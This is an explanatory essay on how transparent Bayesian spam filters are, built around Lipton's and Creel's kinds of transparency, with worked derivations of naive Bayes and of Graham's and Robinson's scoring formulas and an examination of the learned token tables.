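# How transparent are Bayesian spam filters, support vector machines and topic models?

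## What in a learned spam filter could be transparent?

A Bayesian spam filter uses word statistics to separate spam from legitimate e-mail. Someone first sorts a collection of messages into spam and legitimate mail. The program counts the words in each group and uses the counts to classify new messages. The method is one of the older and simpler ones in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples. Two other methods date from roughly the same period: support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes of examples, and topic models, which look for groups of words that tend to occur together in documents. People often call these methods transparent, usually to contrast them with neural networks. But a person can understand one aspect of a spam filter and not another, so calling it transparent is not very informative unless one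 specifies which aspect.

The programmer Paul Graham did much to popularize such filters. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) includes two short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. One turns a word's counts into the probability that a message containing it is spam. The other combines the probabilities of the fifteen most telling words in a new message into a single figure. Graham did not release the rest of the program because, according to *Plan for Spam FAQ*, it ran in a language that was itself unreleased. One chapter of Seibel's textbook *Practical Common Lisp* (2005) gives a fuller listing, covering the core of a similar filter.

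A programmer can read that code in an afternoon, but not the table of word probabilities. Graham's program computed the table's entries from about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and nobody wrote any of them. The results surprised Graham, who had spent some six months writing spam rules by hand. The string "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. "Per" and "FL" were also signs of spam. "Describe" was near-certain evidence that a message was legitimate, because none of the 4,000 spam messages contained it. This first filter recognised about 23,000 different words and strings. Its successor, which Graham (2003) described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, recognised about 187,000.

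### The learner and the classifier

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes two algorithms in machine learning, a learner and a classifier. The learner uses training data, here mail that somebody has already sorted, to set numbers called the learned parameters. The classifier uses those numbers to assign a new message to a class, spam or not spam.

Seibel's chapter uses separate functions for learning and classification, named "train" and "classify". "Train" takes a message and a label, and for every word in the message it adds one to that word's spam count or to its count for "ham", the programmers' word for legitimate mail. "Classify" looks up the words of a new message, computes a score between 0 and 1, and returns "spam" at 0.6 or above, "ham" at 0.4 or below and "unsure" in between. Both functions use the same database of words, which starts out empty. Training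 improves the filter only by changing this database, while the code of "classify" stays the same.

Before either function can run, the program has to split the message into tokens, the units it counts. The values in these tables are learned, but a person wrote the rules that determine which tokens can have one. Graham let letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs form part of a token and treated nearly everything else as a separator. His program also read the message headers and the formatting code, which is how a colour got into the table. Seibel's version accepts only runs of three or more letters, so neither "FL" nor "ff0000" could appear in its table.

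This step reduces the message to a *bag of words*, a record of which tokens it contains, or how often each occurs, without their order. "The bank refused your offer" and "your bank refused the offer" produce the same bag. Seibel's program also ignores repetitions, so it treats "free" the same way whether the word appears once or thirty times in a message.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

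Much of the later literature takes its vocabulary from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, according to whether a person understands the training algorithm, the individual parts of the model, or the model as a whole.

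*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learner. Lipton's example is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians understand how its error changes with the weights and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. A spam filter that learns by counting is also transparent in this sense, because it has no search that could get stuck and the same mail produces the same counts in any order. However, someone can be quite sure that the learner will count "describe" correctly without being able to predict the count.

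*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can put into words. In Graham's table, the entry for "madam" is .99, which is an estimate of the probability that a message containing "madam" is spam. Some of Graham's inputs, such as the tokens "qvp0045" and "7c266675", are not intelligible. Lipton also warns against relying too heavily on parameters that seem to have an obvious meaning, since they can change with the choice and preparation of the inputs. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

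Graham's formula avoids that problem because it computes each entry from that token's counts alone. But its values still depend on how the text is prepared. The first filter gave "free" a single value, about .76. The second kept capitals and exclamation marks and recorded where in the message each token appeared, and Graham lists ten variants of the word, with values from .65 (plain "free" in the body) to .9999 ("FREE" in the subject line). Each of these numbers has a clear meaning, but none is the definitive spam probability of the word "free".

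*Simulatability* is transparency of the whole model. Lipton defines it as a person's ability to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Someone with Graham's table and a pocket calculator could do this for a single e-mail, since only fifteen numbers enter the final calculation, although looking up every token to find those fifteen would take longer than the arithmetic. But nobody can keep the table's 187,000 entries in mind. Lipton notes a similar difference in decision trees, which classify by a series of questions. The tree may be enormous even when the path through it for any one case is short. This suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The spam filter does well on the second and badly on the first.

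What counts as "reasonable" is a matter of opinion, but Lipton argues that human capacity is limited enough for opinions to differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that a linear model or a list of rules can grow too large for anyone to call it simulatable. This is one of Lipton's reasons for questioning the familiar claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

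Lipton treats *post-hoc explanation* as a separate category. A person or a second program explains the model's output after training, and the explanation may be useful without describing how the model works. For example, a mail program might display "this message resembles others you have reported" under every message in the spam folder. That sentence could be true and helpful even if the filter never compared any two messages. A list of the fifteen tokens with their probabilities, by contrast, shows the numbers that the classifier combined. Human explanations of human decisions are probably post-hoc too, since, as Lipton notes, people may decide by one process and explain by another. A designer who tunes post-hoc explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones.

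### A term with two meanings

Lipton's three terms caught on, but the meaning of one of them, algorithmic transparency, shifted. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of some 400 publications, adopts all three terms and credits them to Lipton. It defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output, which is a property of the classifier. But its example is the error surface of a linear model, which is a fact about training, so the same paragraph uses both the old sense and the new one.

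They also nest the three levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and a decomposable model is automatically algorithmically transparent. This is reasonable in the new sense of algorithmic transparency, because anyone who can work through the whole model by hand must understand how it gets from input to output. But it fails in Lipton's sense. Suppose a program generates spam rules by random mutation, keeps the ones that perform best, and finally delivers a rule three lines long. Anyone can apply the rule by hand, but perhaps nobody can say whether the same search would find it again, or would find any good rule for somebody else's mail.

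Whether a model counts as transparent depends partly on the definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class Bayesian models as transparent, but note that a model with overly complex variables may lose simulatability and decomposability. It then has only algorithmic transparency, the lowest of their three levels, which covers models that people can analyse only with mathematical tools. They place support vector machines at none of the three levels, although the mathematics of their training is very well understood, which is the criterion in Lipton's definition of algorithmic transparency.

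The newer usage is still current. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen methods they regard as interpretable on 216 real-world datasets and labelled each method by its main kind of transparency. They class decision trees as simulatable, logistic regression (a linear classifier) as decomposable, and naive Bayes, the family of methods that includes Graham's filter, as algorithmically transparent. They cite Lipton for the scheme but define algorithmic transparency as having a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. In their view, naive Bayes qualifies because it rests on explicit independence assumptions and explicit likelihood functions (formulas for how probable each input is within each class).

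It is not obvious why naive Bayes gets that label rather than a better one. Elsewhere in the paper, Billa and colleagues say that you can directly assess what each feature contributes to a naive Bayes prediction, which sounds much like decomposability. They also say that they did not try to measure interpretability, so the label is a judgement about the form of the method and is not based on an experiment with readers.

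Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an online textbook, still uses "algorithm transparency" in the older sense, which is close to Lipton's. It means knowing how the algorithm learns a model from data, without necessarily knowing the resulting model or any single prediction. This sense is more useful because decomposability and simulatability already cover what happens between input and output. If algorithmic transparency covers that too, no term remains for understanding the learner, which is the part of Graham's filter that people understand best.

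### Code, data and secrecy

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides the subject differently. With scientific software such as climate models in mind, Creel distinguishes knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing what happened when the code ran on a particular occasion.

Creel calls the first *functional transparency*, which means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Creel observes that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the resulting classifier follows. Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the learning algorithm, but Creel says functional transparency should cover both, which roughly matches the aim of the later surveys. According to Creel, functional transparency erodes as a program accumulates kludges, local fixes that work but have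 no theoretical motive. Graham's formula contains something similar. It doubles every count from legitimate mail, a trick found by trial and error that makes the filter less likely to throw away good messages. One such fix does little harm when it is visible and its purpose is stated, but a climate model with decades of them is much harder to understand.

*Structural transparency* is knowing how the code as written brings about the result. Creel places Lipton's decomposability and simulatability here, but she objects to simulatability because following one input through to its output shows only that one path is simple. A model would not count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace led straight to an error message. She asks instead for knowledge of the parts and how they work together. In a spam filter, this can be more useful than tracing the calculation. Graham's second filter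 wrongly caught a message from someone in Egypt who had typed everything in capitals. Tracing the calculation would have shown many high probabilities. They were high because the new code treated capitalised words as separate tokens, and the ones in this message looked like those of a Nigerian scam.

The last of Creel's three, *run transparency*, is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Her examples are cosmic rays that corrupt the stored data of balloon-borne telescopes, and risk scores for criminal defendants that inherit a racial bias from arrest records. Reading the code would not reveal either problem. Lipton's three questions don't cover run transparency, yet it may matter most for a spam filter. Graham's filter treats "describe" as a sign of innocent mail because of what happened to be in his own mail. A message containing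 "Lisp" was very likely to reach him, because he received plenty of legitimate mail about the language and no spam that mentioned it. Graham wanted every user to have a separate table, built from that user's own mail, so two people could run identical code and have quite different filters.

Creel holds that each of the three can occur without the others, unlike the levels in the nested scheme. She also limits her account to opacity that troubles skilled people with full access to the system. Burrell's account is broader and names three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, since a mail provider may hide its filter from competitors or from spammers who would adjust their messages to get past it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people who use e-mail cannot read Lisp. The third is a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over a great many variables at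 once and the way people reason and interpret things, which Burrell illustrates by auditing a spam filter. Publishing the code removes the first obstacle, and teaching people to program removes the second. Graham faced neither, because he had written the program and owned the mail, but he was still surprised by "ff0000".

Lipton advises anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to define the term first. We can then answer whether a naive Bayes filter, a support vector machine or a topic model is transparent by saying which of these kinds of transparency it has.

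## How does a naive Bayes filter learn and decide?

According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (2026), Maron invented naive Bayes in 1961 to sort documents by subject. The method combines Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability, with an assumption about words that is plainly false but makes the arithmetic easy.

### From Bayes' theorem to a sum

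For each new message, the filter needs the probability that it is spam, given the tokens in it. Counting can't supply this directly, because hardly any message repeats an earlier one exactly. Bayes' theorem rewrites it in terms of other quantities:

P(spam | message) = P(spam) × P(message | spam) / P(message)

P(spam) is the *prior*, the share of spam in all mail. P(message | spam) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a spam message would contain just these tokens. The same equation holds for legitimate mail, with the same P(message) at the bottom. Dividing one equation by the other removes that term and leaves the odds:

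P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(message | spam) / P(message | legitimate)]

Odds of 9 to 1 are the same thing as a probability of .9.

The likelihood is still out of reach. If a filter looks at 500 tokens and records only whether each is present, the number of possible messages has 151 digits, and no mailbox could show how common each of them is. So naive Bayes assumes *conditional independence*: among spam messages, the presence of one token makes no difference to the probability of any other, and likewise among legitimate messages. The likelihood then becomes a product with one factor per token:

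P(message | spam) = P(t₁ | spam) × P(t₂ | spam) × … × P(tₙ | spam)

Under this assumption, "unsubscribe" and "mortgage" may still turn up together in mail as a whole, because both are common in spam. But within spam, the presence of one word must not change the chance of seeing the other. Real mail often violates this. For example, spam that contains "sex" is more likely to contain "porn" as well. This is one reason to doubt that the filter's output is a real probability.

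Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(tᵢ | spam) / P(tᵢ | legitimate)]

Programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of hundreds of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The sum is also much easier to read. A token ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds ln 10, or about 2.3. A token equally common in both adds nothing, and one ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts 2.3. The prior adds one more term. A total of zero means even odds that the message is spam, and a total of L means a spam probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ).

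In this formula, "free" adds the same amount to the score of a lottery scam as to the score of a friend's party invitation. This is crude, but it lets a person state a token's effect without knowing the rest of the message.

"Naive Bayes" covers several methods that differ in what they count. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five of them on six datasets that mix fresh spam with the legitimate mail of particular Enron users. Jurafsky and Martin's version counts every occurrence of a token, so thirty occurrences of "free" add thirty times as much to the score as one. Other versions record only whether a token is present, and some of these also use absences. For example, if most of your legitimate mail contains your name, a message without it scores as slightly more likely to be spam. This adds a term for every token the message lacks, but the score is still a sum. A programmer can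 fold the absence terms into the starting value and adjust each token's weight to match, which again leaves one weight per token plus the starting value.

### Training by counting

The learner has to supply the prior and the two probabilities for each token. Jurafsky and Martin show how in an example small enough to check by hand, with film reviews instead of mail. Three training reviews are negative ("just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy", "no surprises and very few laughs") and two are positive ("very powerful", "the most fun film of the summer"). The negative reviews contain 14 words and the positive ones 9. Together they use 20 different words.

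The obvious estimate of a word's probability within a class is its share of the words in that class. "Fun" never occurs in the negative reviews, so its estimated probability there is zero. Because the classifier multiplies the probabilities, that zero would rule out the negative class for any review containing "fun", whatever its other words. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds one to every count, as though each of the 20 words had appeared once more in each class. "Fun" then has a probability of 1/34 among negative reviews and 2/29 among positive ones.

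Now take the new review "predictable with no fun". The program ignores "with" because the word wasn't in the training reviews. The prior odds are 3 to 2 in favour of negative, which gives +0.405. "Predictable" and "no" each add 0.534, and "fun" subtracts 0.852. The total is 0.621, so the program classifies the review as negative with a probability of about .65. This is correct, but the calculation ignores the fact that "no" applies to "fun". It counts "no" against the film because a negative training review contained "no surprises", and it counts "fun" in the film's favour.

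Learning by counting also gives a unique solution. Suppose that a token occurs in k of n spam messages, and let p be the probability that a spam message contains it. The logarithm of the probability of seeing these data is k ln p + (n − k) ln (1 − p). This expression has a single peak, at p = k/n, so the observed share is the one value that makes the data most probable. Smoothing replaces k/n with something like (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is still a single value. Each token's estimate can be calculated exactly, independently of the estimates for other tokens.

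A person can therefore trace any parameter back to the mail behind it. Each token's weight is calculated from two counts and two totals, and searching the training mail for the token finds every message that contributed to the counts. If one of those messages had the wrong label, you can subtract its tokens from one class and add them to the other, and the table will be exactly what it would have been with the right label from the start. This is useful because training mail can mislead the filter. Some users of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that grew out of Graham's proposal, trained it on current spam and old legitimate mail. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the filter very quickly learned that a date in 2001 meant legitimate mail. Anyone puzzled by that entry could find the cause by comparing the dates of the two collections.

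### Early experiments

Naive Bayes came to spam filtering in 1998 with *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues tried it on 1,789 real messages, 1,578 junk and 211 legitimate. They trained the filter on the earlier 1,538 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived later.

Each message became a list of yes-or-no features, most of them words. The researchers also wrote about 35 phrases by hand, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", and about 20 features that were not phrases at all: whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message had an attachment, how much of the subject line was punctuation. Most of the 20 came out of a short brainstorming meeting. The program discarded words that appeared fewer than three times and ranked the remaining features by *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces one's uncertainty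 about the class:

MI(X; C) = Σ P(X, C) × log [P(X, C) / (P(X) × P(C))]

The sum runs over the combinations of feature value and class, and it is zero when the feature is equally common in both classes. The classifier used the 500 features with the highest values. Sahami and colleagues did not test rigorously whether 500 was the best number. They also expected the selection to reduce violations of the independence assumption, since fewer features have fewer dependencies between them.

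The filter classified a message as junk only if the message's probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. In the table, precision is the share of messages the filter put in a class that belonged there, and recall is the share of messages belonging to a class that the filter put there.

| Features | Junk precision | Junk recall | Legitimate precision | Legitimate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 97.1% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
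| Words and phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Words, phrases and other features | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

These percentages fit a test set of 175 junk and 76 legitimate messages. Using words alone, then, the filter misclassified five legitimate messages and missed ten junk messages. Adding the hand-written phrases corrected one of the five errors on legitimate mail. Adding the other features corrected the remaining four and cut the missed junk to three. The numbers are small, but the improvement came from features that people devised and the learner only weighted.

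The same arithmetic leaves 1,403 junk and 135 legitimate messages for training. With a prior estimated from those figures, every test message started with log-odds of about +2.34 before any of its tokens counted. The 99.9% threshold corresponds to log-odds of 6.91, so the features had to add about 4.6. Sahami and colleagues did not think the classifier's probabilities were very accurate, but they judged the threshold reasonable after looking at the values.

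They also tried splitting junk into pornographic and other junk, expecting a better fit, but junk recall fell from 94.2% to 77.0%. This was partly because each subclass had fewer messages, so its counts, though exact, gave less reliable estimates.

In a more realistic trial, they trained a filter on 2,593 messages from a year of one user's email and tested it on everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones as junk. One was a spam message forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...". The other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine industry.

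The right threshold depends on what happens to a message the filter catches. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, gives a rule for setting it. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block when the odds of spam exceed λ. A threshold of 99.9% corresponds to a λ of 999, so blocking one legitimate message counts as much as letting 999 spam messages through. The paper reports tests of a words-only filter on 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages.

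With λ at 1 or 9, the filter was consistently better than no filter. With λ at 999, it was better only in one configuration with 300 features, where it blocked no legitimate mail and caught about 63% of the spam. At that setting, blocking one legitimate message would have counted as worse than letting through all 481 spam messages. They concluded that the filter wasn't safe enough if blocked mail was deleted, but was viable if, for example, the sender got the message back with a request to try another address.

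### Graham's recipe

Graham had not read the 1998 papers when he wrote his own filter, and parts of it are unorthodox. From the counts in his two collections of about 4,000 messages each, the program computes three numbers for each token:

b = occurrences in spam / number of spam messages

g = 2 × occurrences in legitimate mail / number of legitimate messages

p = b / (b + g)

The program caps b and g at 1, which they could otherwise exceed because a token can occur more often than there are messages. It leaves out any token whose spam count plus twice its legitimate count is less than five. It also keeps p between .01 and .99, so a token that never occurs in spam gets a p of .01.

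For a new message, the program looks up every token, giving .4 to any it has no entry for. It keeps the fifteen tokens whose values are furthest from .5, in either direction, and combines them:

P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If P is above .9, the message is spam. Like the doubling, the limits and the .4 came from trial and error.

Graham later gave two reasons for using only fifteen tokens. A filter that counted every word would miss long spam messages, such as those that tell the sender's life story before mentioning money, and spammers could easily fool it by adding random text. The drawback of the limit is that a token's effect depends slightly on the other tokens in the message, since it contributes nothing if fifteen others have spam probabilities further from .5.

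This is nearly the same as the sum derived above, but it lacks the prior term. Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, which are the product of the fifteen values of p/(1 − p). Each value equals b/g, the token's frequency in spam divided by its (doubled) frequency in legitimate mail. Each token therefore contributes ln [p/(1 − p)] to the log-odds, and the limits of .01 and .99 on p keep that contribution between −4.60 and +4.60.

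Tim Peters (2002), a programmer who worked on SpamBayes, pointed out the omission on a mailing list within days of starting to use the formula's ideas. He derived the combination rule from Bayes' theorem and showed that it is correct only if half of all mail is spam. He therefore advised training on roughly equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. That advice seems to go further than the algebra requires. Graham divides each count by the size of its own collection, so unequal collections don't by themselves shift the values, and a programmer could add back the missing prior. Still, SpamBayes' developers found in practice that unbalanced training caused problems. Graham said he had left the prior out on purpose because the proportion of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that it was worthless as a predictor.

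Peters also wondered whether the doubling was making up for the missing prior, if Graham really received twice as much legitimate mail as spam. If so, it overcompensates, because a prior of 1 to 2 would subtract ln 2, or 0.69, from the total only once. Doubling the legitimate counts subtracts 0.69 from the contribution of every token that stays within the limits, which could be all fifteen.

The filter still worked well on Graham's mail. Over one month, the improved version missed four of about 1,750 spam messages. He counted five false positives among some 7,740 legitimate messages, but he did not trust that rate because the sample was small and he expected to fix some of the causes. These results come from one programmer testing the filter on his own mail.

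### One message worked through

Graham found most spam a dull example because all fifteen tokens had the maximum value of .99. He also printed the values for one "quite atypical" spam message, in which some tokens suggested spam and others suggested legitimate mail. The third column below converts each value to its log-odds contribution, ln [p/(1 − p)].

| Token | Spam probability | Contribution |
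|---|---|---|
| madam | .99 | +4.595 |
| promotion | .99 | +4.595 |
| republic | .99 | +4.595 |
| shortest | .0472 | −3.004 |
| mandatory | .0472 | −3.004 |
| standardization | .0735 | −2.534 |
| sorry | .0822 | −2.413 |
| supported | .0902 | −2.311 |
| people's | .0902 | −2.311 |
| enter | .9075 | +2.283 |
| quality | .8921 | +2.113 |
| organization | .1245 | −1.950 |
| investment | .8568 | +1.789 |
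| very | .1476 | −1.754 |
| valuable | .8235 | +1.540 |

The seven positive contributions add up to 21.51 and the eight negative ones to −19.28, which leaves 2.23. The odds are e to the power of 2.23, or about 9.3 to 1, so the probability is 9.3/10.3. Unrounded values give .9028, while Graham printed .9027.

The message was only just classified as spam. Its log-odds were 0.03 above 2.20 (ln 9), which corresponds to the threshold of .9. More of its tokens were evidence of legitimate mail than of spam, but the three words at .99 were enough to put it over the threshold. If Graham had included a prior for a mailbox with two legitimate messages for every spam, the total would have dropped to about 1.54 and the probability to .82, and the message would have reached his inbox. It would also have got through easily with the 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues used.

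Graham could explain several of the entries. "Madam" came from spam that began "Dear Sir or Madam", and the word never occurred in his legitimate mail. "Republic" came mostly from Nigerian scams, plus one or two messages that mentioned Korea and South Africa. He called "enter" a genuine miss because it usually appeared in unsubscribe instructions, but this message used it innocently. The right verdict depended partly on that mistake, since the other fourteen tokens add up to −0.06, slightly on the legitimate side. In the running filter, though, a sixteenth token would have taken the place of "enter".

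We can infer roughly what the counts were for some of the words. In Graham's full figures, "shortest" and "mandatory" have the same value to nine decimal places, and "supported" and "people's" have the same value to eight. This happens when the counts for two words are in the same ratio, which is most likely when the counts are small. In collections of equal size, one occurrence in spam and ten in legitimate mail would give .0476, very close to the value for "shortest", so a word that looks like strong evidence that an email is legitimate may have occurred only about a dozen times.

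### A different way of combining the evidence

SpamBayes initially used Graham's combination rule but later dropped it. Its developers found that nearly every message scored close to 0 or 1. These scores were right for most mail, but some legitimate messages scored near 1 and some spam near 0, so the filter could be wrong even when its score indicated near certainty. Correlated clues were part of the problem. Spam formatted as a web page contained "font", "table" and "#FF0000" together, and the rule counted them as separate pieces of evidence, which also penalised legitimate mail with the same formatting.

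The replacement came mostly from Gary Robinson, who described it in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. He made two changes. The first concerns rare words. If p is a word's value computed from the counts (without Graham's doubling) and n is the number of messages containing it, the filter uses

f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

where x is the value one would assume for an unknown word and s is the weight given to that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with x = .5 and s = 1. A word seen in a single spam message then gets .75, and one seen in ten spam messages and no legitimate ones gets about .95. This replaces Graham's fixed limits with something that depends on how much mail stands behind the number.

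The second change is in how the filter combines the f values. Robinson borrowed a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate experiments. The filter multiplies the f values of the message's n words, takes −2 times the logarithm of the product, and looks up the probability that a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom (a standard reference curve in statistics) would produce a result at least that large. This probability, H, is close to zero when the message has many more innocent words than expected by chance. The same calculation with 1 − f gives S, which is close to zero when there are many incriminating words. The final score is (1 + H − S)/2.

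If the evidence is strong on both sides, H and S are both close to zero and the score is close to .5. For the fifteen values from Graham's atypical spam, H is about .08 and S is about .03, so the score is .52, whereas Graham's rule gave .90. SpamBayes labels such messages "unsure" and leaves them to the user. In *How low can you go?*, Peters (2003) described the old rule's confidence in such cases as absurd and said the new rule scored its "spectacular failures" as solidly unsure. People who looked at the unsure messages usually agreed that they were hard to classify.

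Robinson reports that the new rule also agreed with human judgement more consistently than naive Bayes in large tests, though he did not know whether its handling of dependent words was the reason. Bogofilter, another open-source filter, adopted the method as well. But the rule is harder to interpret because a token no longer adds a fixed amount to the score. Its effect depends on H and S, which depend on all the other tokens. A person can still calculate the score with a chi-square table, but can't list fifteen contributions that add up to it.

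### Bayesian filters in 2025 and 2026

In 2002 Graham contrasted his method with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up points for suspicious features. He complained that nobody, including its developers, could say what a point meant. SpamAssassin has since adopted his method alongside its many other rules. Its Bayes plugin uses an algorithm based on *A Plan for Spam* with Robinson's chi-square combination, and a group of rules uses the result. The project is still active and released version 4.0.2 in August 2025.

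Rspamd, a newer open-source filter, also has a Bayes classifier with chi-square combination, but its tokens are combinations of nearby words within a window of five. These tokens capture some of the word order that a bag of words ignores, but there are about five times as many of them as there are words. By default Rspamd doesn't store the text of the tokens, so an administrator who opens the database will find counts without the phrases they belong to. An optional setting also lets the filter learn from messages that its other rules have scored as clearly spam or clearly legitimate, so even someone who traced a parameter back to its messages might find that no person had labelled them.

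People evidently still use the classifier. Help Net Security's *Rspamd 4.0.0 ships memory savings, a new scan protocol* (2026) reported that version 4.0.0 changed how Rspamd spreads each user's Bayes data over several servers, so operators with such a set-up had to migrate the data first. In September 2026, Răileanu and Luca tested Rspamd beside commercial products for their *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026). They found that much current phishing is hard to block because the messages look like ordinary invoices or account notices and the harm only appears after the reader follows a link. Such messages contain little that a table of word counts could use to identify them. Graham predicted in 2002 that future spam would similarly consist of a neutral sentence and a web address.

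Large mail providers also use other methods. Google said in 2015 that Gmail's spam filter had begun using an artificial neural network. Among open-source filters, the development version of SpamAssassin includes a new plugin that trains a small neural network on a vocabulary of up to 10,000 words. The training runs through the existing Bayes system, so administrators must keep the Bayes plugin on to train the network. Rspamd has an experimental neural network that, according to its *Neural network module*, classifies each message a second time using the results of the filter's other checks.

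## What do the filter's learned numbers tell a reader, and what do they hide?

Graham thought the real advantage of a Bayesian filter was that "you know what you're measuring". He criticized SpamAssassin's points on this basis, asking how many a message should get for containing the word "sex". His own table gave "sex" a spam probability of .97. That figure might be wrong, but it has a definite meaning, and Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining it with other evidence.

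Graham meant this to apply to both the table's entries and the final figure for a message, but it is much closer to the truth for the entries.

### Learning from the entries

Graham reports that the word "click" appears in 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his legitimate mail, which makes it about 66 times as common in spam. In a mailbox that is half spam, a message containing "click" would have a 79.7/(79.7 + 1.2), or 98.5%, probability of being spam. Anyone with the two collections could repeat the count and get the same answer. A hand-set score of 2.5 points can't be checked this way, because a developer could test whether 2.5 works better than 2 but not whether it is correct.

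Besides the weight of "ff0000", Graham learned from the entries that "though", "tonight" and "apparently" were good evidence of legitimate mail. In his second filter, "Act" had a spam probability of 98% and "act" only 62%. Graham attributes the difference to the number of commands in spam, since a command usually begins with its verb.

Tim Peters used the entries to find faults in his data. His early tests for SpamBayes combined legitimate messages from a mailing list about the programming language Python with spam that Bruce Guenter had collected. The program recorded how often each token was among the most extreme ones in a message. When Peters started including the "To" line, "bruceg" became one of the two tokens it counted most often. The filter was partly recognising spam by Guenter's address, which would be useless on anybody else's mail. In a mailing-list discussion with Robinson (2002),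 Peters said that whenever he got great results for bad reasons, looking at the most-used tokens had instantly shown him why.

Greg Louis, who was testing Bogofilter, described a similar case in the same discussion. A harmless message scored about .93, partly because it contained "fetchmail-5.9.14", the name and version number of a mail program. Louis had added a lot of spam to his collection since that version came out, so the token had appeared mostly in spam.

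Even sensible entries can reveal a problem with a test. Peters (2002), in *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, ignored message headers and got a false positive rate of about 0.7%. The most-used token was "wrote:", which was among the fifteen strongest 8,060 times in tests on 27,000 messages. Next came "Python". The most useful sign of spam was the HTML code for a line break, because the mailing list contained almost no HTML mail. These clues are plausible, but they mean that the filter was largely separating discussions of Python from everything else, which the error rate alone would not have revealed.

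### Entries that are not quite probabilities

Graham's constants make each entry harder to interpret. Because he doubled the counts from legitimate mail, the entry for "click" would be 79.7/(79.7 + 2.4), or 97.1%, if the word appeared once in each message that contained it. Without the doubling, it would be 98.5%. That small change in percentage halves the odds, from 66 to 1 to 33 to 1.

That assumption matters too, because Graham counted occurrences and divided by the number of messages. Suppose a word appears once in each of ten spam messages and ten times in a single legitimate one. Ten of the eleven messages containing it are spam, but if the two collections are the same size, Graham's formula gives 10/(10 + 20), or .33, so the word counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

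Robinson's version avoids this problem by counting messages. But he points out that the result is still the probability for an imaginary world in which half of all mail is spam. With the undoubled figures for "click", the probability would be 88% in an inbox with 10% spam and 99.8% in one with 90% spam. Robinson defends the assumption on the grounds that a filter should judge a message by its own characteristics and not by how much spam its recipient gets. That is sensible for a filter, but it means that the entry measures the strength of the evidence, not the chance that a message with the word is spam in this user's mailbox.

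*First result from Gary Robinson's ideas* (Robinson, 2002) quotes and answers an example from Peters in which "Nigeria" appears in 50 of 100 spam messages and 50 of 200 legitimate ones. Half the messages containing the word are spam, which suggests a value of 1/2. But it appears in half of the spam and only a quarter of the legitimate mail, so comparing the rates gives 2/3. Graham's doubling brings the value back to 1/2. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, and someone who saw only the number in the table couldn't tell which method had produced it.

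Rare words are a more serious problem. In Graham's mail, "Dalco" occurred 3 times and "optmails", as part of a web address, occurred 1,223 times, all in spam. His old method would have given both the maximum value of .99, which Graham said didn't feel right. He then gave .9999 to tokens found only in spam if they had occurred more than ten times, and .9998 if they hadn't. This puts the two tokens in the right order, but .9998 means odds of about 5,000 to 1, and three occurrences are weak evidence for odds that high.

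Robinson objected that Graham's fixed value of .4 dealt with words the filter had never seen but not with words it had rarely seen. A word that has appeared in only one message, which was spam, has an uncorrected value of 1, yet one message is not enough to be certain that the next one containing the word will be spam. He fixed this with the formula that pulls rare words towards a neutral starting value. He derived it by treating each new message with the word as a coin toss, with spam as heads, and combining the tosses so far with a prior belief about the coin. With his suggested settings, and assuming each occurrence was in a separate message, "dalco" gets a value of .875, or odds of 7 to 1, and "optmails" gets odds of 2,447 to 1, which seem much more reasonable.

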